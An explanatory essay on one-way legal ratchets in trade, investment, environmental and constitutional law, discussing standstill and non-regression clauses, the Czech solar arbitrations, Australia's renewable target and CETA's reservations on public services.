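# The costs of one-way legal ratchets: correcting mistakes, adapting to change and keeping policy choices open

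## What is a one-way legal ratchet, and why do lawmakers adopt one?

A one-way legal ratchet is a rule that allows movement in one direction and forbids or penalises movement back. The name comes from the toothed wheel in a winch, which turns one way while a catch stops it from turning the other. Legal ratchets usually apply to a level of protection, such as the limit on how much water a new showerhead may use, or a level of market openness, such as the share of a domestic company that foreigners may own. People who write such rules generally expect a later government to want to go back, and they want to make that difficult.

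American appliance law has a clear example. Under the federal statute on efficiency standards, the Energy Secretary may not amend a standard in a way that "increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product, or the maximum allowable water use of showerheads, faucets and toilets. When President Trump ordered a return to older, looser standards in early 2025, *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, cited that sentence as the reason the order could not succeed. The sentence contains no exception, so it is an absolute ratchet. A qualified ratchet allows loosening that meets a stated test.

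Even an absolute ratchet binds only some people. The appliance rule binds the Secretary, but Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute. A constitutional rule binds the legislature too. A treaty binds the whole state, which to change course must withdraw, accept the penalty for breach, or persuade its partners to agree to the change.

### Standstill, ratchet and non-regression

The European Commission's *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016) uses one example to distinguish two clauses in trade agreements, the standstill and the ratchet. A country promises in a trade agreement to allow 30% foreign ownership of domestic companies. It later chooses to raise the limit to 40%, and then a new government wants the old limit back. Under a standstill clause, a promise not to become more restrictive than on a fixed date, the country may return to 30% whenever it wishes, though it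 may not go lower. Under a ratchet clause, each voluntary improvement automatically becomes the new minimum, so the country has to stay at 40% even though it never promised to.

Both clauses apply only to limits on market access and to discrimination against foreign suppliers. The European Commission notes that a country under either clause can still introduce capital requirements for banks or qualification requirements for a profession, provided that domestic and foreign firms face the same rules.

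A non-regression rule forbids lowering an existing level of protection, most often environmental protection. Such a rule normally works as a ratchet, because any protection a government adds becomes part of the existing level that later governments must keep. InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, an entry on a UN portal for environmental treaties, defines the principle in absolute terms, as a ban on any weakening of environmental law. The entry draws on the French jurist Prieur, whose own account is much looser. Prieur's *Non-regression in environmental law* would let a species come off the list of protected wildlife once it is no longer endangered, and would lift a ban on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless. On this view, the wording of the law may change as long as the actual protection of health and nature does not fall.

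### The rule in symbols

Let L(t) stand for the level of protection or openness in year t, with year 0 as the date of the promise and a higher L meaning more of it. A standstill requires

L(t) ≥ L(0) for every later year t,

while a ratchet requires

L(t+1) ≥ L(t) for every year t.

The floor is the minimum level that the law allows at a given time. Under a standstill, the floor is always L(0). Under a ratchet, it is the highest level the country has reached so far. In the ownership example, L(0) is 30 and L(1) is 40, so setting L(2) at 30 satisfies the standstill but breaks the ratchet, and setting it at 25 breaks both. A ratchet requires L(t) ≥ L(t−1) ≥ … ≥ L(0), so any level that satisfies the ratchet also satisfies the standstill.

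Adding a justification test changes the condition to

L(t+1) ≥ L(t), or J holds,

where J is the statement that the step back has an acceptable reason. If J can never hold, the ratchet is absolute; if any reason at all will do, there is no ratchet. Everything therefore turns on what counts as a reason, who has to prove it and who judges. The chain of inequalities also breaks. Once a justified step has lowered the level, next year's comparison starts from the lower point, and a series of steps, each with a decent reason behind it, can carry the level below where it began.

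In European case law on Turkish migrants, the same wording has taken all of these forms. The association rules between Turkey and the European Economic Community bar "new restrictions" on Turkish workers and business people, which appears to impose only a standstill. In *Toprak and Oguz* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state that had relaxed its rules after the starting date also could not return to the stricter ones. The European Migration Network's *National implementation of CJEU case law on the EEC Turkey Association Agreement* treats that ratchet reading as settled. EU Law Analysis (2014) describes a later case, *Dogan* (2014), in which Germany had refused to let Mrs Dogan join her husband, after thirteen years apart, because she could not write German. The court accepted that a new restriction may stand if it serves an overriding public interest, suits that purpose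 and goes no further than necessary. Germany still lost because its refusals were automatic and took no account of individual circumstances.

Somebody has to decide what L measures. The choice of baseline, the past state of law or of the world used for comparison, can settle a case before anyone argues about reasons. Australia once defined its renewable energy target for 2020 in two ways, as 20% of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. The legislature later cut the second figure to 33,000. Mitchell and Munro (2023), in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, point out that this was a step back in gigawatt-hours but not as a percentage, because the original figure had relied on too high a forecast of demand.

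It can also be unclear which changes a ratchet covers. Denmark made permanent residence permits harder to get than they had been when the rules on Turkish workers began to apply, but the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber) of 4 July 2024* (2024) found no "new restriction". A worker without a permanent permit could still live and work in Denmark on a temporary one, so the change had not reduced the freedom that the clause protects.

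### Where such rules exist

A large share of one-way legal ratchets are in trade and investment treaties. Mitchell and Munro count 158 states that have at least one agreement with an environmental non-regression clause covering investment, and 109 that have at least one with a clause covering trade. Many of these clauses are modeled on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), signed in 1992. Services agreements often add ratchet clauses for market access, using schedules that list the measures each country wants to keep.

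The US Clean Water Act prohibits, with some exceptions, new discharge permits that are weaker than the ones they replace, according to Legal Planet. In human rights law, the UN committee that oversees economic, social and cultural rights has condemned "any deliberately retrogressive measures" since 1990. A state that takes such a measure must show that it first considered all the alternatives, so this ratchet is qualified. Ecuador's 2008 constitution recognises non-regression for the environment, and Prieur cites court rulings from Hungary, Belgium, Brazil and Spain that apply the idea.

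Scholars disagree about whether these ratchets amount to a general principle of law. In *Never Look Back*, Bryner (2022) regards non-regression as already part of international and domestic environmental law and wants judges to apply it. Mitchell and Munro find that only a handful of national legal systems recognise such a principle, and that the Paris Agreement's requirement that each climate pledge go beyond the last came out of practical bargaining over how to raise ambition. Their reading of the negotiating record is more persuasive on what the law now is, because many separate ratchets that states adopted for different reasons do not establish a general duty never to go back.

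### Why lawmakers adopt them

Governments are tempted to break long-term promises. Suppose a government wants private firms to build solar farms and promises them guaranteed prices for twenty years. Once the farms are built, the government may see cutting the price as a way to save money without losing any solar panels. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when the government announced it stops being best once other people have acted on it. Because firms can foresee the cut, some will never build unless something prevents it.

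Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic all reduced support for renewable energy, and investors took them to arbitration. In the two dozen or more awards that Mitchell and Munro review, tribunals typically protected investors to whom officials had given a clear and direct promise. They held that other investors could not expect a law to stay the same merely because it was law, but could expect any change not to be irrational or disproportionate. A ratchet in the treaty would partly supply the promise that these other investors lacked.

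Lawmakers also adopt ratchets because countries compete for investment. Two neighbours may both prefer strict pollution rules but relax them because each fears that factories will move across the border. American negotiators had this worry about Mexico when they drafted NAFTA, which declared it inappropriate to attract investment by relaxing environmental measures and stated that a party "should not" do so. The agreement that replaced NAFTA changed "should" to "shall" and allows economic countermeasures against a party that breaks the rule. A mutual ratchet helps because both countries simultaneously give up the option of undercutting each other. However, it does not close the existing gap between their rules. A country that starts with weak rules may keep them, and its neighbour with strict rules has more to lose by signing.

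Some losses happen too slowly for anyone to object. Prieur observes that governments seldom announce a retreat from environmental protection. Instead, they curtail the public's procedural rights in the name of simplification, or amend a rule so that it has little effect. If a government trims a protection by 3% a year, no single cut makes the news, but about 26% of the protection is gone after ten years. A rule that compares each year with the one before exposes the first cut, but only if the loss shows up in the measured level. A ratchet on the text of a law, for example, would not reveal that inspections had stopped.

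Lawmakers may also adopt a ratchet to prevent irreversible harm. A legislature that keeps an unneeded forest reserve can leave a later one to open it to logging, but no later vote can bring back species that died out because a needed reserve was opened. This difference is a good reason to make protections harder to loosen than to tighten. It is a weaker argument for an absolute ratchet than it first appears, because an absolute ratchet would also make the unneeded reserve permanent.

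Prieur addresses the classic democratic objection to legal ratchets. Thomas Paine denied that any generation had the power of "binding and controlling posterity", and the French declaration of rights of June 1793 held that one generation cannot subject later ones to its laws. Prieur argues that this principle also counts against repealing environmental protection, because a generation that does so imposes a degraded world on its successors, which binds them more tightly than a statute would. This reply is strong for extinct species and contaminated aquifers, but it does little to justify a ratchet on foreign ownership, where a new law could reverse the effects of a wrong decision in either direction.

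Commitments in services agreements usually record how open a market already is, so they become outdated as countries liberalise further on their own. This gives trade negotiators another reason to adopt a ratchet clause, which the European Commission says keeps the agreement up to date without another round of talks.

### What a ratchet can cost

Critics of ratchets make three complaints. The first is failure to correct, where the ratchet keeps in force a rule that was mistaken from the start. The second is failure to adapt, where the rule suited its time but the world has since changed. The third is loss of policy space, the range of measures a government can adopt without breaching its legal commitments. In this case, the rule may be neither mistaken nor out of date, but a later electorate wants something else.

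Correcting a mistake and adapting to change are hard to tell apart in practice. The Czech Republic designed its solar subsidy in 2005 on the assumption that solar power would produce 15 gigawatt-hours by 2010. The actual figure was 616, chiefly because the price of panels had collapsed, and consumers' electricity bills rose steeply. Whether that was a bad forecast or a change in circumstances, the government had a respectable reason to cut the subsidy. Mitchell and Munro find that the non-regression clauses now common in trade and investment treaties make no allowance for such reasons, though a complainant must still show a link between the step back and the encouragement of trade or investment.

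Lost policy space is harder to count as a drawback, because a ratchet is meant to take choices away from later governments. The Trade Justice Movement, a campaign group, objects in its briefing *Trade and services* that once a country has opened an industry to foreign firms under standstill and ratchet clauses, a later government will struggle to renationalise it. An investor in that industry would call this the benefit. Which of them is right depends on how good the reasons for the ratchet were in that industry, and on whether the voters who lose the choice had a say in giving it up.

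A ratchet can also discourage changes that it does not forbid. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government relax a national air quality standard, but areas that had not yet met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before. Legal Planet explains that this makes relaxation much less valuable to the industries that would lobby for it. Fear of liability can also deter lawful reforms. Under some investment treaties, a foreign investor can sue the state directly for breaching the non-regression clause, and the state would owe compensation for all the harm even if it had acted reasonably. No investor had brought such a claim when Mitchell and Munro wrote, but a cautious finance ministry may drop a lawful reform because its lawyers cannot rule one out. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when a government decides against a measure because of the legal consequences it expects.

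A ratchet can also discourage governments from raising standards or liberalising in the first place. In UN talks on a new environmental treaty, New Zealand and Canada warned that a non-regression clause could lead states to set lower standards to keep room for later changes. Both were arguing against a rule that would have bound them, and their warning was only a prediction, but the reasoning is sound. Under a standstill, a government that caps foreign ownership at 30% can try 40% for three years and then go back. Under a ratchet it cannot go back, so the safe course is to stay at 30%. This cost is much harder to count than the steps back that a ratchet openly blocks, because the clause does not forbid the move to 40% and nobody will file a complaint about a liberalisation that did not happen.

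## How can a ratchet turn a mistake into lasting law?

A ratchet can preserve a bad rule because whoever applies it compares the new law with the old one and need not ask whether the old one was good. The American law professors Jeffries and Levinson objected to one-way rules on this ground in *The Non-Retrogression Principle in Constitutional Law* (1998). They wrote that the US Supreme Court had begun to hold that a government breaks the Constitution when it reduces an existing protection, but not when it "arrives at the same place via a different route".

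Suppose landlords in two states may lawfully refuse gay tenants. The first state never had a law against it, while the second passed one in 1990 and repealed it in 1996. Their laws are now identical. If the Constitution requires such a law, both states are in breach, and if it does not, neither should be. But under a pure rule of non-retrogression (the American term for non-regression), only the second state is in breach, because it repealed a protection it had once granted.

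In the earlier notation, a rule about content sets a fixed minimum M and requires L(t) ≥ M, so two states with the same L(t) always get the same verdict. A ratchet requires L(t) ≥ L(t−1), so the verdict also depends on last year's law.

### The case against judging by direction

Joseph Landau, a Fordham law professor and a critic of the argument, gives the fullest later account of it in *Rescinding Rights* (2022). He goes back to *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city charter amendment that suspended a fair housing ordinance and required a referendum before the city could pass another. The Court ruled that the amendment placed special burdens on racial minorities in the process of government. Jeffries and Levinson thought the amendment was struck down because it took away a power to help minorities that some unit of government had previously held.

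They accepted that result because, on race, they saw an emerging national consensus and a recognised constitutional policy behind the Court's decisions. Existing doctrine also did little about discrimination by private landlords and employers, so it made "practical sense" to stop governments from repealing laws that addressed it. They objected to later uses of the method, above all in *Romer v. Evans* (1996), where the Court struck down a Colorado constitutional amendment that cancelled local protections for gay people. A rule against reversing progress presupposes that somebody has decided what counts as progress. In their view, the Court of the 1960s had decided this for race, but the Court of the 1990s had borrowed the technique without any comparable agenda. They described it as "habituated to movement but with no idea where to go".

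A judge who blocks a repeal presumably thinks the repealed protection was worth having. Non-retrogression lets the judge block it without saying so, by objecting only that the government moved backwards. Jeffries and Levinson criticised this as substance disguised as procedure. If nobody has to justify a protection, nobody has to re-examine it either, so foolish rules are protected as much as wise ones.

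The two professors wrote that legislatures had "sensibly employed" versions of the ratchet in statutes, most prominently in Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, which barred changes to voting rules that would leave racial minorities worse off. They also described American pollution programmes that take some past quality of air or water as a floor, unless there is a compelling social or economic reason to pollute more. In statutes like these, the legislature has stated what it values and set the baseline, and it can repeal the law if it works badly. A ratchet that judges read into a constitution has none of these features, which is probably the best reason for treating the two differently.

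However, even a sensible statutory ratchet starts from the arrangements that already exist. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act did not apply to parts of New Orleans's system of government that were older than the statute, so Section 5 left those parts unchanged even if they were unfair to black voters.

Landau thinks the sceptics overlooked how people arrange their lives around the law they have. In the two-state example, a couple in the second state may have taken a job and moved house because the 1990 law protected them. *Revoking Rights* (Konnoth, 2015) adds that taking a right away intrudes more on a person's autonomy than never granting it, and that institutions are more likely to behave improperly when they revoke a right than when they decline to grant one. A state's legal history can therefore matter even when its current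 law is the same as another state's.

This is a good answer to the claim that direction never matters, but a weaker defence of keeping a mistaken rule for ever, as Landau's own cases show. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that New York City could not cut off welfare benefits without a trial-type hearing, although nobody had a constitutional right to the benefits. After a fair hearing, the city could still stop paying. In 2020 the Court blocked the Trump administration from ending a programme that protected people who had come to the country as children from deportation, largely because officials had not properly considered how much those people relied on it. The claimants' reliance entitled them to a hearing in the first case and a better explanation in the second. Landau's argument therefore supports a qualified ratchet, with notice or compensation for those who lose. Landau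 accepts that this protection would not favour one political side, since the same reasoning would make it harder for a future progressive Court to withdraw gun rights.

### Why the errors gather on one side

Suppose that the right level of protection is L\* and never changes. Every few years a new government estimates it afresh and legislates its estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. With no ratchet, the law wanders around L\* and is right on average. Under an absolute ratchet, a government can enact its estimate only if the estimate is above the floor, so after n rounds the level is

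L(n) = L\* + max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is the error in one estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average excess is zero after one round, 0.56σ after two, 1.16σ after five and 1.54σ after ten. None of these governments was biased. Overestimates stay in the law and underestimates do not, and that is enough to push the level steadily above the mark.

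A standstill does less damage because its floor stays at L(0), which locks in only the founding year's error. Real governments learn from experience and copy each other's errors, so the drift is probably slower than in the model. Some upward drift may also be worthwhile where too little protection would do permanent harm. But in the model, honest mistakes alone are enough to make the law too strict, and such mistakes are common in regulation that depends on forecasts.

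### Two forecasts that missed

The Czech solar subsidy is an example. Solar output in 2010 was already some forty times the forecast. In 2011 it rose to 2,182 gigawatt-hours, according to Mitchell and Munro, or about 145 times what the subsidy's designers had planned for 2010.

The scheme contained a small ratchet. The regulator could not lower the guaranteed price for new plants by more than 5% from one year to the next. This limit must have seemed a reasonable way to reassure investors while the cost of panels was falling slowly. But if a new plant gets a price of 100 and has costs of 90, its margin is 10. If costs then fall by 30% in a year, to 63, the price can fall only to 95, and the margin for new plants rises to 32. So the reward for building more plants grew when the country needed to reduce it.

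Parliament then changed the scheme itself, imposing a 26% levy on solar power, ending a tax exemption and lengthening the depreciation period, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's case report *Solar energy claims brought by German investors against Czechia are dismissed* (2018). Czechia argued in its defence that producers were making windfall profits, above the rate of return originally planned under the scheme.

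Whether these changes lowered the level of protection depends on what L measures. The same is true of Australia's 2020 renewable energy target, which the government had expressed both as a share of electricity and as a quantity.

| Baseline | Before the change | After the change | Step back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech solar output | 15 GWh forecast for 2010 | 2,182 GWh in 2011 | No |
| Czech support written into law | Guaranteed price and tax exemption | 26% levy, no exemption | Yes |
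| Czech investors' return | The return originally contemplated | At or above it, according to Czechia | Disputed |
| Australian renewable share | 20% | 20% | No |
| Australian renewable quantity | 41,000 GWh | 33,000 GWh | Yes |

The disputed row is the most troublesome. Czechia's argument required an original rate of return, and the figure at issue was 7%. According to *Jürgen Wirtgen & others v. The Czech Republic, PCA Case No.2014-03* (2019), a summary of the arbitration that followed, the dissenting arbitrator Gary Born objected that this figure had no basis in the text of the Czech act. If a state may choose its baseline after a dispute has begun, it can usually find one that makes its cut look like a restoration of the original rate.

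In Australia, both baselines were on the record before anyone proposed a cut, but they support opposite judgments of it. A country might expect to use 200 units of electricity and legislate for 40 of them, or 20%, to be renewable. Demand then turns out to be 160. If the country keeps the quantity at 40, renewables supply 25%, which is more than the legislature intended. If it cuts the quantity to 32, the share stays at 20%. Fossil-fuel generation, which would have been 160 units under the original plan, is 128 with the cut and 120 without it. A defender of the cut will correctly say that it leaves less fossil-fuel generation than the plan would have, and an opponent will correctly say that it leaves more than if the legislature had done nothing.

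Mitchell and Munro point out that the non-regression clauses now in trade and investment treaties settle the matter mechanically, because their benchmark is the legislation. By that measure both countries regressed, even though each could say it was returning the law to its original aim. A drafter's choice between a percentage and a quantity, which may have seemed trivial at the time, can therefore later determine whether the state has broken a treaty.

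### Clauses that ignore the reason

Mitchell and Munro (2019) explain in *No Retreat* that the typical clause applies only if a state has waived or weakened an environmental measure and did so to encourage investment or trade. Neither condition depends on whether the state had a good reason. Ontario repealed its emissions trading scheme to "create jobs" and let businesses grow. Mitchell and Munro think the clauses were meant to catch repeals like Ontario's, but they consider the Czech cut a reasonable response to a design that had not worked as intended. They complain that the clauses do not distinguish between the two.

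A few treaties limit their non-regression clauses. In the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) treaties with Indonesia and Ecuador, the clause applies only where gaining a competitive advantage was the state's "sole intention", and some Canadian treaties apply their general exceptions to the clause.

The complaint is right about the wording but may slightly overstate the risk in the Czech case. To win under a typical clause, a complainant would have to argue that the subsidy cut lowered electricity prices, that lower prices helped the economy and that a healthier economy attracted investment. Mitchell and Munro concede that a case gets harder to prove with each added causal link. The clauses seem more dangerous for corrections that cut business costs directly. If a misplaced decimal point makes an emission limit ten times too strict, correcting it will immediately save factories money,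 and that saving can easily count as an encouragement to invest.

Investment tribunals have been much more willing to consider a state's reasons for changing the law, because the cases so far were decided on a different promise, "fair and equitable treatment". This promise is the source of the rule that a change in the law must not be irrational or disproportionate. In cases against Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic, tribunals accepted that a state may cut support to contain a crisis in public finances, limit rises in electricity prices or correct faulty modelling.

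The Czech cases show how this works. In October 2017 the *Wirtgen* tribunal dismissed the German investors' claims in full, with Born dissenting. In May 2018 another tribunal rejected a similar claim by Antaris, a company. IISD's *The Czech Republic fends off another claim* reports that the majority relied on the public purpose of fighting rising consumer costs and windfall profits, and on the investors' failure to research the investment properly. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Antaris Solar GmbH and Dr. Michael Göde v. The Czech Republic*, the tribunal thought they should have realised that the solar boom was a fast-moving political issue and that the law might change. Law360's *Czech Republic Wins 4 Cases Over Solar Energy Incentives* reports that Czechia also defeated four other investors, who sought more than $21 million in total.

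The country did not win every time. In 2017, investors led by the Natland group established that it was liable to them, and in December 2023 a tribunal awarded them $15 million and most of their costs, according to Fountain Court (2024), a London barristers' chambers. Taking the state's reasons into account thus gave it a chance to defend a correction, but also made the result less predictable for everyone.

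Mitchell and Munro worry that non-regression clauses could take that chance away. The older treaties in the Czech disputes had no such clause. Under a newer treaty, a tribunal may decide that a state which promised not to weaken environmental law has given up its right to treat such a weakening as reasonable, and the defence that succeeded in *Wirtgen* would then fail. This prediction about how arbitrators will read the two clauses together is untested, but it follows from the ordinary principle that the parts of a treaty should fit together.

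### Telling a correction from a retreat

Defenders of strict clauses can reply that a backsliding government will rarely admit it, and that "we are correcting a mistake" is about the most respectable excuse it can give. If treaties excused every correction, more governments would soon use that excuse. Konnoth describes how such claims work in disputes over rights. The side taking a right away says that it is restoring an earlier and proper state of affairs, and that the losers never really had the right or held it only until someone corrected the error. The side losing the right calls the same change a revocation. Courts and legislatures adopt whichever description suits the outcome they favour, and Konnoth thinks they do so partly to shore up their own legitimacy.

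Mitchell and Munro suggest a starting point for an outsider, such as an arbitrator or a neighbouring government, trying to tell a correction from a retreat. A step back looks suspect when the law was working as its designers had envisaged and nothing outside it had changed. On this view, the Trump administration's repeal of the Clean Power Plan was a retreat. The administration justified the repeal by "$33 billion in avoided compliance costs", but those costs were a known consequence of the plan, and the administration did not want to impose them. The Czech subsidy was plainly not working as envisaged.

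A government can defend a cut much more easily if the assumption that failed was written down before the dispute began. The Czech forecast and the Australian 20% figure both predated the cuts, so nobody could accuse either government of inventing them as an excuse. The 7% return is weaker evidence if Born is right about the text.

The size of the change also helps show whether it is a real correction. Lower demand may justify cutting the quantity, but only until it matches the original share. The Czech Constitutional Court considered something similar when members of parliament asked it to strike down the solar levy, and it upheld the levy after looking at what a plant would still receive. Another test is whether the government would correct errors in the other direction. If Australians had used more electricity than forecast, a government committed to the 20% target would have raised the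 quantity.

Motive is the least reliable guide to whether a government is correcting a mistake or retreating. The Australian government that cut the renewable target in 2015 had repealed the country's carbon price the year before, saying that this would "enhance Australia's international competitiveness". That is a fair reason to distrust it, but the forecast of demand had been too high. Requiring only a respectable purpose does not work well either. *Dissenting Opinion of Mr Gary Born* quotes the *Antaris* majority's view that investors may expect a state not to act in ways "unrelated to some rational policy". The majority rejected the claim against the solar levy partly on that basis, and almost any competent government that wanted to backslide could meet the same standard. It would be safer to ask whether the forecasting error alone would justify the whole change, and to treat anything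 beyond that as a retreat.

A government that expects to want looser rules later could game even this. It could adopt an optimistic forecast, take credit for an ambitious target and then "correct" the target when the forecast fails. Independent forecasts would make that harder, but they would not have helped much in the Czech case, because the collapse in panel prices surprised almost everyone.

Experience with qualified ratchets, which allow some backward steps, suggests that it is hard to define those steps consistently. The UN committee on economic and social rights has been trying for decades to say which ones it allows, and *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* identifies ten distinct versions of the committee's doctrine. Some legislatures have preferred a narrower exception. The US Clean Water Act, for instance, allows a weaker permit where the old one rested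 on a technical mistake. The American appliance statute has an absolute ratchet, so a standard that everyone agreed was an error would stay in force until Congress changed the law.

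## What do ratchet clauses in trade agreements take away from later governments?

A ratchet clause in a trade agreement limits later governments to a degree that depends largely on the annexes, where each country lists the rules it wants to keep. The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement between the EU and Canada (CETA), signed in 2016, is a useful example because campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic said it would stop governments from taking back privatised services.

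CETA uses a negative list, so it covers every service the parties do not expressly exclude. *CETA and public services* (Puccio, Schöllmann and Sabbati, 2017) sets out the two main obligations for covered services. Under national treatment, a government must treat foreign firms at least as well as domestic ones. Under market access, it may not impose quotas, monopolies or exclusive rights, even if these shut out domestic and foreign firms alike. A public monopoly over sewage therefore breaches the agreement unless an exception covers it. The World Trade Organization's older General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) mostly uses a positive list, so these two obligations apply only to services a country has named.

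Trade lawyers call the exceptions reservations. An Annex I reservation lets the government keep, renew or amend an existing measure, provided that any amended version is no less compatible with the agreement than the measure was "immediately before the amendment". That wording makes the clause a ratchet rather than a standstill. An Annex II reservation also protects future measures by letting the government "adopt or maintain any measure" in the sector named in the reservation.

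### A sewage works under each kind of reservation

Suppose a city runs its sewage works as a public monopoly when the agreement takes effect. Five years later the council repeals the monopoly, and a foreign firm builds a treatment plant. Bills rise, and a new council wants the monopoly back.

| Reservation for the monopoly | May the city keep it at the start? | May the city restore it after opening the market? |
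|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Annex I, with a ratchet | Yes | No |
| Annex I, with a standstill only | Yes | Yes |
| Annex II | Yes | Yes |

The two Annex I rows differ only in the ratchet, so comparing them shows what the ratchet takes away, which is the option of returning to a monopoly that the treaty once allowed. Roy and Sauvé note in *Preferential Frontiers in Services Trade Governance* that Australia accepted a standstill without a ratchet in the services chapter of its 2015 agreement with China. If there is no reservation, the loss comes from the negative list, under which the monopoly was unlawful from the first day.

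In CETA, the EU reserved the right to take any measure on drinking water, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*. For sewage, the campaign group European Water Movement (2016) found that only Germany had a market-access reservation, and a chart by a German municipal utility, Stadtwerke Karlsruhe (2016), also shows an entry for Germany and none for the EU. In the EU's next large agreement, with Japan, negotiators left out Germany's waste-water reservation for the most important mode of supply, according to the German energy and water industry association BDEW (2018), which concluded that Germany now had to grant market access. *Public services in EU trade and investment agreements* (Krajewski, 2013) uses the phrase "list it or lose it" for the risk of a negative list, under which an agreement's commitments apply to every sector a government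 does not list as an exception.

However, other EU countries have some protection for sewage services, because CETA also contains a public-utilities clause. It allows public monopolies or exclusive rights in services that a member state regards as public utilities. The clause lists environmental services as an example, so a French or Polish city could probably rely on it to restore a sewage monopoly. It is weaker than the drinking-water entry. Krajewski (2016), in *Model clauses for the exclusion of public services from trade and investment agreements*, points out that "public utilities" has no settled meaning in trade law or EU law, and that the clause covers only investment and only part of the market-access rule. A city that discriminated against foreign firms could not use the clause as a defence.

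The example also assumes that the city repealed its monopoly. Many cities instead keep the monopoly and award a private firm a concession to run the service for a fixed period. An exclusive concession is itself a restriction on market access, so a city that grants one has arguably not liberalised anything that the ratchet could lock in, and could run the service itself when the contract ends. The EU's trade commissioner, Malmström (2018), gave a related assurance in *Parliamentary question* that CETA contains no commitments on service concessions. The ratchet is therefore more likely to bind a government that opened the market by law than one that only awarded a concession.

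### The critics' case

In *Trade Treaties, Privatization, & Austerity*, Sinclair (2019), a researcher at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, accepts that trade agreements rarely force a government to privatise, but objects that they lock privatisation in. The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) quotes the same argument in *EU trade agreements and public services*. The Trade Justice Movement lists ratchet and standstill clauses among its main concerns in its *Written Evidence to the International Trade Committee's Inquiry on Trade in Services*.

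A simple model shows why this matters to people who lose elections. Suppose that each election is a coin toss between a party that wants a public monopoly and a party that wants an open market, and that the winner does as it likes within the law. Without a ratchet, the monopoly is in place about half the time. With a ratchet, it survives n elections only if the first party wins every one of them, which has a probability of

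(1/2)ⁿ,

or one in sixteen after four elections. The party that favours an open market needs to win only once. Real politics is less tidy, and a party in office may leave a service alone for many other reasons, but the advantage to one side does not depend on which policy is better.

Most agreements exclude services "supplied in the exercise of governmental authority", defined narrowly as those supplied neither commercially nor in competition with anyone else. Krajewski reports that WTO members agreed in 1998 to interpret this definition narrowly. Police and courts qualify, but a public hospital that charges fees, or a public school in a town with private schools, may not. Puccio and colleagues mention broader readings that would protect a non-profit monopoly, but the EU evidently did not want to rely on them, since it added reservations for health, education and social services.

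Market-access rules can also restrict policies that aren't protectionist. Sinclair gives the example of a rule that only non-profit organisations may provide child care or addiction counselling. The rule treats local and foreign companies the same, but it breaches the ban on requiring a particular legal form, so a government that wants to keep it must list it as a reservation. A later government can introduce such a rule without breaching the agreement only if an earlier one secured an Annex II reservation that covers it.

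In a 2016 study commissioned by EPSU and the Vienna Chamber of Labour, Krajewski, a German law professor, proposes excluding public services from these agreements entirely. Under the study's model clause, an agreement "does not apply to public services" or to measures that regulate, provide or finance them. The clause defines a public service as an activity on which a national, regional or local authority has imposed special rules or obligations in the general interest, such as a duty to serve every household, a price cap or a monopoly. If a city awards a bus concession with fixed routes and fares, the bus service becomes a public service, and neither the operator nor a rival company that objects to the concession can bring a claim under the investment chapter.

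One objection is that each state could then decide for itself how much of the treaty applies to it. Krajewski replies that a state would have to impose real obligations, not just apply a label, and that the existing exclusion for governmental authority already depends on how each country organises its services. That addresses sham declarations, but a government could still wait until a foreign firm had built a treatment plant, then remove the plant from the treaty by imposing a price cap in the general interest. The definition is also very broad. It includes rules aimed at high quality, safety and affordability, and most countries have such rules for banks, taxis and telephone companies. The clause would restore policy space, but by withdrawing much of what the state promised in the treaty.

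A narrower version in the same study would exclude public services only from investor-state dispute settlement, the kind of arbitration that the solar investors used against Czechia. Other governments could still complain of a breach. Unions have pressed for the broad exclusion. In *A positive signal*, the European trade union confederation CESI welcomed a European Parliament vote to exclude public services from a planned Trade in Services Agreement and from later treaties. Negotiations on that agreement stopped in 2016.

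### The defence

A firm considering building a sewage plant wants to know whether it will still be allowed to operate in fifteen years. Unlike a standstill, a ratchet protects the firm even if the country opened the market voluntarily after signing the treaty. Roy and Sauvé add that a negative list gives investors more information, because it records the restrictions actually in force, while the limits in a positive-list schedule may be much tighter than current practice.

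Defenders also point out that governments can reserve whatever they want to protect. The EU and its member states placed most of their CETA reservations about public and private provision in Annex II, where no ratchet applies. They also wrote an exception into Annex I that lets a member state selling shares in a public hospital or school restrict who buys them. The reservation treats future restrictions of this kind as if they already existed. Other negotiators have weakened the ratchet itself. In the investment chapter of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement, the ratchet starts to apply five years after the agreement takes effect. Roy and Sauvé note that five countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines, are exempt.

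This is a strong reply to the claim that trade agreements abolish public services, but it answers the concern about later governments less well, because the government that signs the agreement chooses the reservations. Sinclair observes that their scope often reflects the ideology of the party in power during the negotiations. A government that believes in private water companies, for example, has no particular reason to protect its successor's right to get rid of them.

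Canada's negotiator defended CETA's openings for sewage treatment by saying that they reflected promises Canada had already made under GATS, and that CETA added no new obligations on water, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. If so, Canadian cities had already lost some of their freedom before CETA. But a new agreement can make an old opening harder to reverse by adding a ratchet. *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2013), written by two members of the WTO's secretariat, found no ratchets in GATS schedules.

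Adlung and Mamdouh mainly examined whether using a positive or negative list affects how much countries promise. They compared 19 positive-list agreements with 21 negative-list agreements and measured how often each went further than the parties' GATS commitments. On market access, the average was 26.6% for positive lists and 57.9% for negative lists. On national treatment, it was 21.9% and 62.2%. They doubt that the lists caused the difference, because countries that already want to open their markets may choose negative lists, and countries that promised little under GATS can easily improve on it.

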